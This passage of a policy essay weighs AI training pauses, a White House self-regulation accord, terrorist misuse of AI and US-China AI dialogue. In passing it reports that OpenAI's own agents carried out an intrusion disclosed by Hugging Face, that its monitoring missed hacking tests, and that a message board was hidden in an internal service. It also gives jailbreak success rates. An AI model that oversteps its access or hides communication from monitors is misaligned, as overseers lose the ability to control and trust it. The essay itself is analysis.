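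Verification methods are immature, which is a stronger objection to an international cap than to a company's pause. Inspectors can find large data centres, because they need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, but would find it much harder to detect a few researchers working on a better training method. Scher and colleagues want to ban some of that research because better methods would make models trained below the cap steadily more capable. Cameras in data centres cannot enforce such a ban. Even an honest company's pause is hard to follow from outside, as OpenAI's three weeks of silence in October showed.

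Nobody has to trust the technology before building it. The letter asks only for it to be built, and governments could then test it on companies that pause voluntarily. An embedded evaluator could have confirmed the October restart the same day.

President Trump rejects any slowdown in AI development. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and accused those who wanted a slowdown of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, which does not itself slow development.

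His objection is strongest against a one-sided pause. An agreement that also bound China would remove only part of it, since Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead. IFP's version should be easier for him to accept because it would keep that lead, and even extend it with tighter chip controls, so that the country would have room to slow down if automated research became dangerous. The president's opposition makes a legal requirement to pause unlikely while he is in office, but it doesn't stop a company from pausing by choice or settle whether a requirement would be wise.

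### The White House accord

The administration instead offered the accord of 29 September, under which companies police themselves through internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

None of these commitments caps training or requires a pause, and a company that ignored its auditor's advice would not break any law. Chinese developers haven't signed them.

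The accord could still do some good. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June might well have noticed that the company's monitoring didn't cover its hacking tests, because auditors are good at finding gaps in procedures. OpenAI would still have decided whether to close that gap, and the auditor would probably not have spotted a message board hidden in an internal service.

### Whether a pause makes terrorism less likely

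A pause doesn't remove the AI tools terrorists already have. The chatbots that former Boko Haram members described would have kept working, and nobody can recall Kimi K3. A pause can only delay the next dangerous ability, and when one company pauses, the delay lasts until another company offers that ability. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the skills its agents used in July. People could then use those skills against targets they choose.

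The worked example assumed that a one-sided training pause would cut terrorism by a quarter over a year. OpenAI's pauses were far too short for that. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so a two-week delay could remove at most about 4% of the year's risk, even if the delayed model caused all of it.

A delay has a lasting effect on risk only if someone uses the time well. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pause doesn't account for all of this improvement, since OpenAI had already been improving its safeguards with each release.

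Against a persistent attacker, the improvement is also smaller than it looks. If the attacker tried ten different jailbreaks with independent chances of success, at least one would almost certainly work on the older model, and the chance of at least one working on Astra would still be about 59%. But the attacker would usually need more attempts on Astra, which gives the provider more opportunities to notice and close the account.

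Longer or repeated slowdowns could matter more, especially in biology. IFP warns that if AI speeds up its own development, defenders will have less time to prepare for each new danger. Suppose a country needs three years to build factories for emergency vaccines, and AI that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is two years away. The country will be exposed for one year. If automated research brings that AI forward by a year, the country will be exposed for two. Slowing the research back down would prevent the extra year, provided the country kept building the factories.

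An international cap could keep terrorists' abilities near today's level for much longer. Scher and colleagues list preventing misuse among its benefits, although their main aim is to prevent human extinction. A cap would still leave today's models in use, including open-weight ones, so governments would also need access limits and DNA screening.

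## US–China talks on terrorist misuse of AI

Access limits and DNA screening protect a country less when its rival doesn't have them. An attacker whom an American company refuses can download a Chinese open-weight model or order DNA from one of the many suppliers in China. The United States needs help from China, its main competitor in AI, to close those routes.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI and national security before officials did. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on the subject. Kyle Chan, a member of the dialogue, argues in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the two countries could work together against terrorists and criminals despite their rivalry. The essay was published with replies from other members.

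US and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In a reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng writes that the talks produced nothing substantive because the two governments perceived different threats and had different policies, and because of political changes in Washington. Later that year, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng considers this agreement largely symbolic, but also evidence that rivals can agree about dangers neither will accept.

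In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade negotiations. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

The two governments described the results differently. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry kept calling it AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the talks planned for November as inaugural, citing the US administration. But *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that China's commerce ministry had already counted the New York meeting as the first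 AI dialogue under the trade talks.

A more serious difference is that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, whereas Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments can run an incident channel by themselves, but they can't keep dangerous models from terrorists if developers in other countries publish them.

Terrorism has been only a small part of these talks. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent thinks future discussions could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, including terrorists and criminals. The September announcement was less specific. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and didn't explain which incidents would justify using it or what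 each side would share.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date of the next exchange. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it covered. Beforehand, Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

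Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Chinese state media reported a broader remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them.

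Two and a half years after Geneva, the governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they appear to have announced no specific measure against terrorists' use of AI.

### Why terrorism looks like the easiest subject

A cap on training would require each country to give up some of what it is competing for. Keeping AI from terrorists would require them to give up much less, since neither government wants terrorists to have it. Both countries have power stations, banks and crowded cities to protect, and a contagious pathogen released in one could soon reach the other. Zheng argues that the two countries can therefore restrict what third parties may use without restricting each other's development.

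The two countries also have some practice in fighting crime together. Chan notes that American and Chinese police have shared information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs to a limited degree. In Shenzhen, Xi praised their cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If they can cooperate against drug traffickers and fraudsters while they argue about chips, they can probably do so against terrorists too.

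This argument is strongest for biological attacks, because both governments can more easily treat a lone attacker with a pathogen as a common enemy. It is weakest for hacking, because governments hack each other and some of their hackers may also work for themselves. Bessent has called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and claims that attackers are using them. Chinese officials could therefore take an American request for help against a hacking group as an accusation, and some of the group's members might work for the Chinese government.

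### Definitions, secrets and chips

The two governments don't agree on who is a terrorist. China's government justified its mass surveillance in Xinjiang as a fight against terrorism. If Chinese officials asked an American provider for the records of suspected terrorists, those suspects might include Uyghur activists living abroad. A provider that complied would help an autocracy find its critics. If it refused, China could accuse the United States of sheltering terrorists.

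Qi Haotian, who also replies to Chan, suggests avoiding this problem by cooperating on particular dangerous uses without first settling political differences. Two governments can agree that no chatbot should help anybody make a pathogen more contagious, whatever they think of the person asking. Western rules already work this way. GNET notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists dangers such as CBRN and cyberattacks, but not terrorism separately.

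An agreement limited to biological and major cyber capabilities would be easier to reach, but it would leave out most actual terrorism, including most of what former Boko Haram members described. The documented cases involve bombs, guns and knives. A request for help planning a raid may look much like a question about security, and providers often need to know something about the person to judge it, which brings back the dispute over definitions.

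Fear of revealing secrets is another obstacle. A good test for biological misuse contains questions that an attacker would like answered and shows which attacks the testers consider possible. Its scores reveal how capable a model is. American officials haven't even published their August framework for reviewing models, so they are unlikely to share much of it with China.

Bessent leads for the United States on both trade and AI, and China treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. This gives the dialogue powerful participants and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could suspend it. The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still met, so the link to trade hasn't yet ended the dialogue.

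### What each measure would require

Chan proposes that the US and China adopt common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency channels. Michael O'Hanlon, another Brookings scholar, supports these measures and also proposes screening people who seek advanced DNA synthesis tools. Standards for publishing model weights would extend this cooperation to models that no provider can withdraw once their weights are public.

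| Measure | What each side would have to disclose | What each side would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That something has gone wrong, and what it knows about the cause | Less chance of mistaking a terrorist attack for an attack by the other state |
| Shared threat information | Prompts, patterns of use and perhaps names, which also show how it monitors users | Warning of plots that involve both countries' models |
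| Common tests | Methods and some questions, and possibly its models' scores | Fewer poorly protected models for attackers to switch to |
| Standards for open-weight models | Test results before release | More time before terrorists can run a dangerous model privately |
| DNA synthesis screening | Its list of dangerous sequences and how well suppliers comply | Fewer suppliers willing to fill an order that others refused |

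The incident channel needs the least disclosure. Chan gives the example of an attacker who strikes one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the other government knows the truth. In July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A US official called during those four days might have denied American involvement in good faith and been wrong. The channel would be more useful if callers could report what they had ruled out and how confident they were.

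Threat information is more valuable and more sensitive. Former Boko Haram members said the group used DeepSeek and several American chatbots, so neither country's companies would have seen everything it asked. American providers would probably disclose more, because people around the world use their closed models. In return, they could learn what users ask Chinese models after an American one has refused. *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions a user who tried to produce a guide to developing a bioweapon, a case Google reported publicly. In such a case, a provider could share the user's methods without the user's name. Governments could limit the exchange of names to cases involving a specific threat of violence. This would protect most dissidents, but not those whom China falsely accused of planning an attack.

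Chan argues that common rules would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. In the earlier example, safeguards on closed models would block 40% of biological attackers, but half of those blocked would switch to an open model, leaving a benefit of 0.3. If common rules reduced switching to a quarter, the benefit would rise to 0.45. Chinese developers can build models that refuse well, since MiniMax ranked close behind Claude in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Each government could keep its exact questions secret and share only its test subjects and grading methods, but it would then have to trust the other's results for any model it couldn't test itself.

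Standards for open-weight models would probably do most to reduce terrorism. In the worked example, each extra month before an equivalent open model appears adds about 0.07 to the net benefit of access limits, so extending the delay from four months to a year would raise that benefit from 0.08 to 0.65. The United States would therefore still gain from making some concessions to secure such a delay, as long as they raised the expected loss from rivalry by less than about 19%.

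China would bear most of the burden of limits on open models, because its developers make the leading ones and gain customers and influence by publishing them. China has its own reason to accept limits, since terrorists can use those models against it too, and in October it proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. But its negotiators would probably want something in return, and easier access to chips is the obvious request.

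The United States would be asking China for more DNA screening than it requires at home, so it would have a stronger case if Congress first extended screening to private buyers. Each country would benefit from screening orders within its own borders even if the other did nothing, and would benefit more if attackers couldn't order from the other country instead.

### Whether Beijing would use an agreement for advantage

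A sceptic would expect China to take what was useful from such an agreement and ignore the rest. Chinese officials could use American tests to improve their own hacking tools, learn from shared prompts how American companies detect misuse, and promise to restrict open models while quietly letting favoured developers publish them. They could also threaten to leave the talks whenever Washington tightened chip controls.

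The Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. O'Hanlon notes that nobody has created a good system for verifying that treaty, and he expects AI and biology to be harder to police than nuclear weapons because laboratories and computers are less conspicuous. He thinks cooperation against terrorists will probably work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another.

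The Chinese contributors' conditions may add to the sceptic's doubts. Qi wants rules that don't broadly limit the spread of AI capabilities, out of concern for poorer countries' development. Zheng wants to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes", arguing that AI resources are already widely spread. But American chip controls are also a form of technology denial, so the same principles would support China's demand to lift them.

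The distrust is mutual. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reports that Bessent, who is leading the talks for the United States, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A Chinese official who heard this might reasonably doubt that the United States would keep an agreement that slowed its own AI development.

The best reply is that several of these measures need very little trust. A country that screens its own DNA orders is safer whether or not its rival cheats. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and the British and American institutes already test Chinese ones. A government would therefore soon discover if the other had allowed a dangerous release, and although it couldn't recall the weights, it could stop making concessions. The two governments can start by sharing threat information from old cases whose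 details would reveal little.

Qi recommends this sort of gradual approach, in which officials start with small projects and build working relationships before attempting anything ambitious. The sceptic's objections remain strong against sharing detailed tests of unreleased models, because a country can't check what it receives or take back what it gives, but they are much weaker against an incident channel.

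Changes in the AI race could also disrupt gradual cooperation. The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that anything like an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the effect of Trump's confidence, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk just when more powerful Chinese models make an agreement more valuable.

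### When restrictions frighten a rival

Restrictions meant to keep biological capabilities from terrorists might also encourage a state to build biological weapons. Paxton argues that governments pursue such weapons for reasons such as security, prestige or regime survival, and that their beliefs about a rival can matter more than the rival's actions. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about each other and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

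American politicians and executives call for keeping China away from the benefits of advanced AI, and prominent people claim that the technology has a 10 to 25% chance of ending humanity. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders may therefore see their exclusion as a threat, whatever reassurances they hear, and begin to suspect that the United States would use its lead to develop biological weapons. If they responded with their own programme, American officials would have reason to fear the same of China. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: what one country does to protect itself looks threatening to another, which reacts in kind.

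Trusted access could feed such suspicions. A scheme that gives powerful biological models only to vetted American laboratories might look like a weapons programme to Chinese officials, though US officials see it as a precaution against terrorists.

Even a small increase in the chance of a state biological attack could cancel the benefit of access limits. Suppose a state attack would be ten times as damaging as the terrorist one in the worked example, or 3,000 units. Access limits reduce the expected loss from biological terrorism by 0.75 units. Raising the yearly chance of a state attack by 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000, would add the same amount back.

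Paxton shows how this could happen but offers no evidence that it is happening. He also gives a reason to doubt it when he notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons. A government frightened by American AI might prefer to build more missiles, or better AI. His argument therefore supports explaining biological restrictions carefully to rivals rather than dropping them.

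Explanations alone may not be enough, because a country with a secret programme would give the same ones. Reassurance is more convincing when a country that was lying would lose more by offering it. The United States could publish its rules for deciding who may use restricted biological models, keep military laboratories out of the civilian scheme, and let scientists from other countries apply. It could also let foreign experts examine records of how approved laboratories use the models, if China did the same. Those records would contain valuable medical research, so companies would resist, and each government would worry that the experts were there to copy it.
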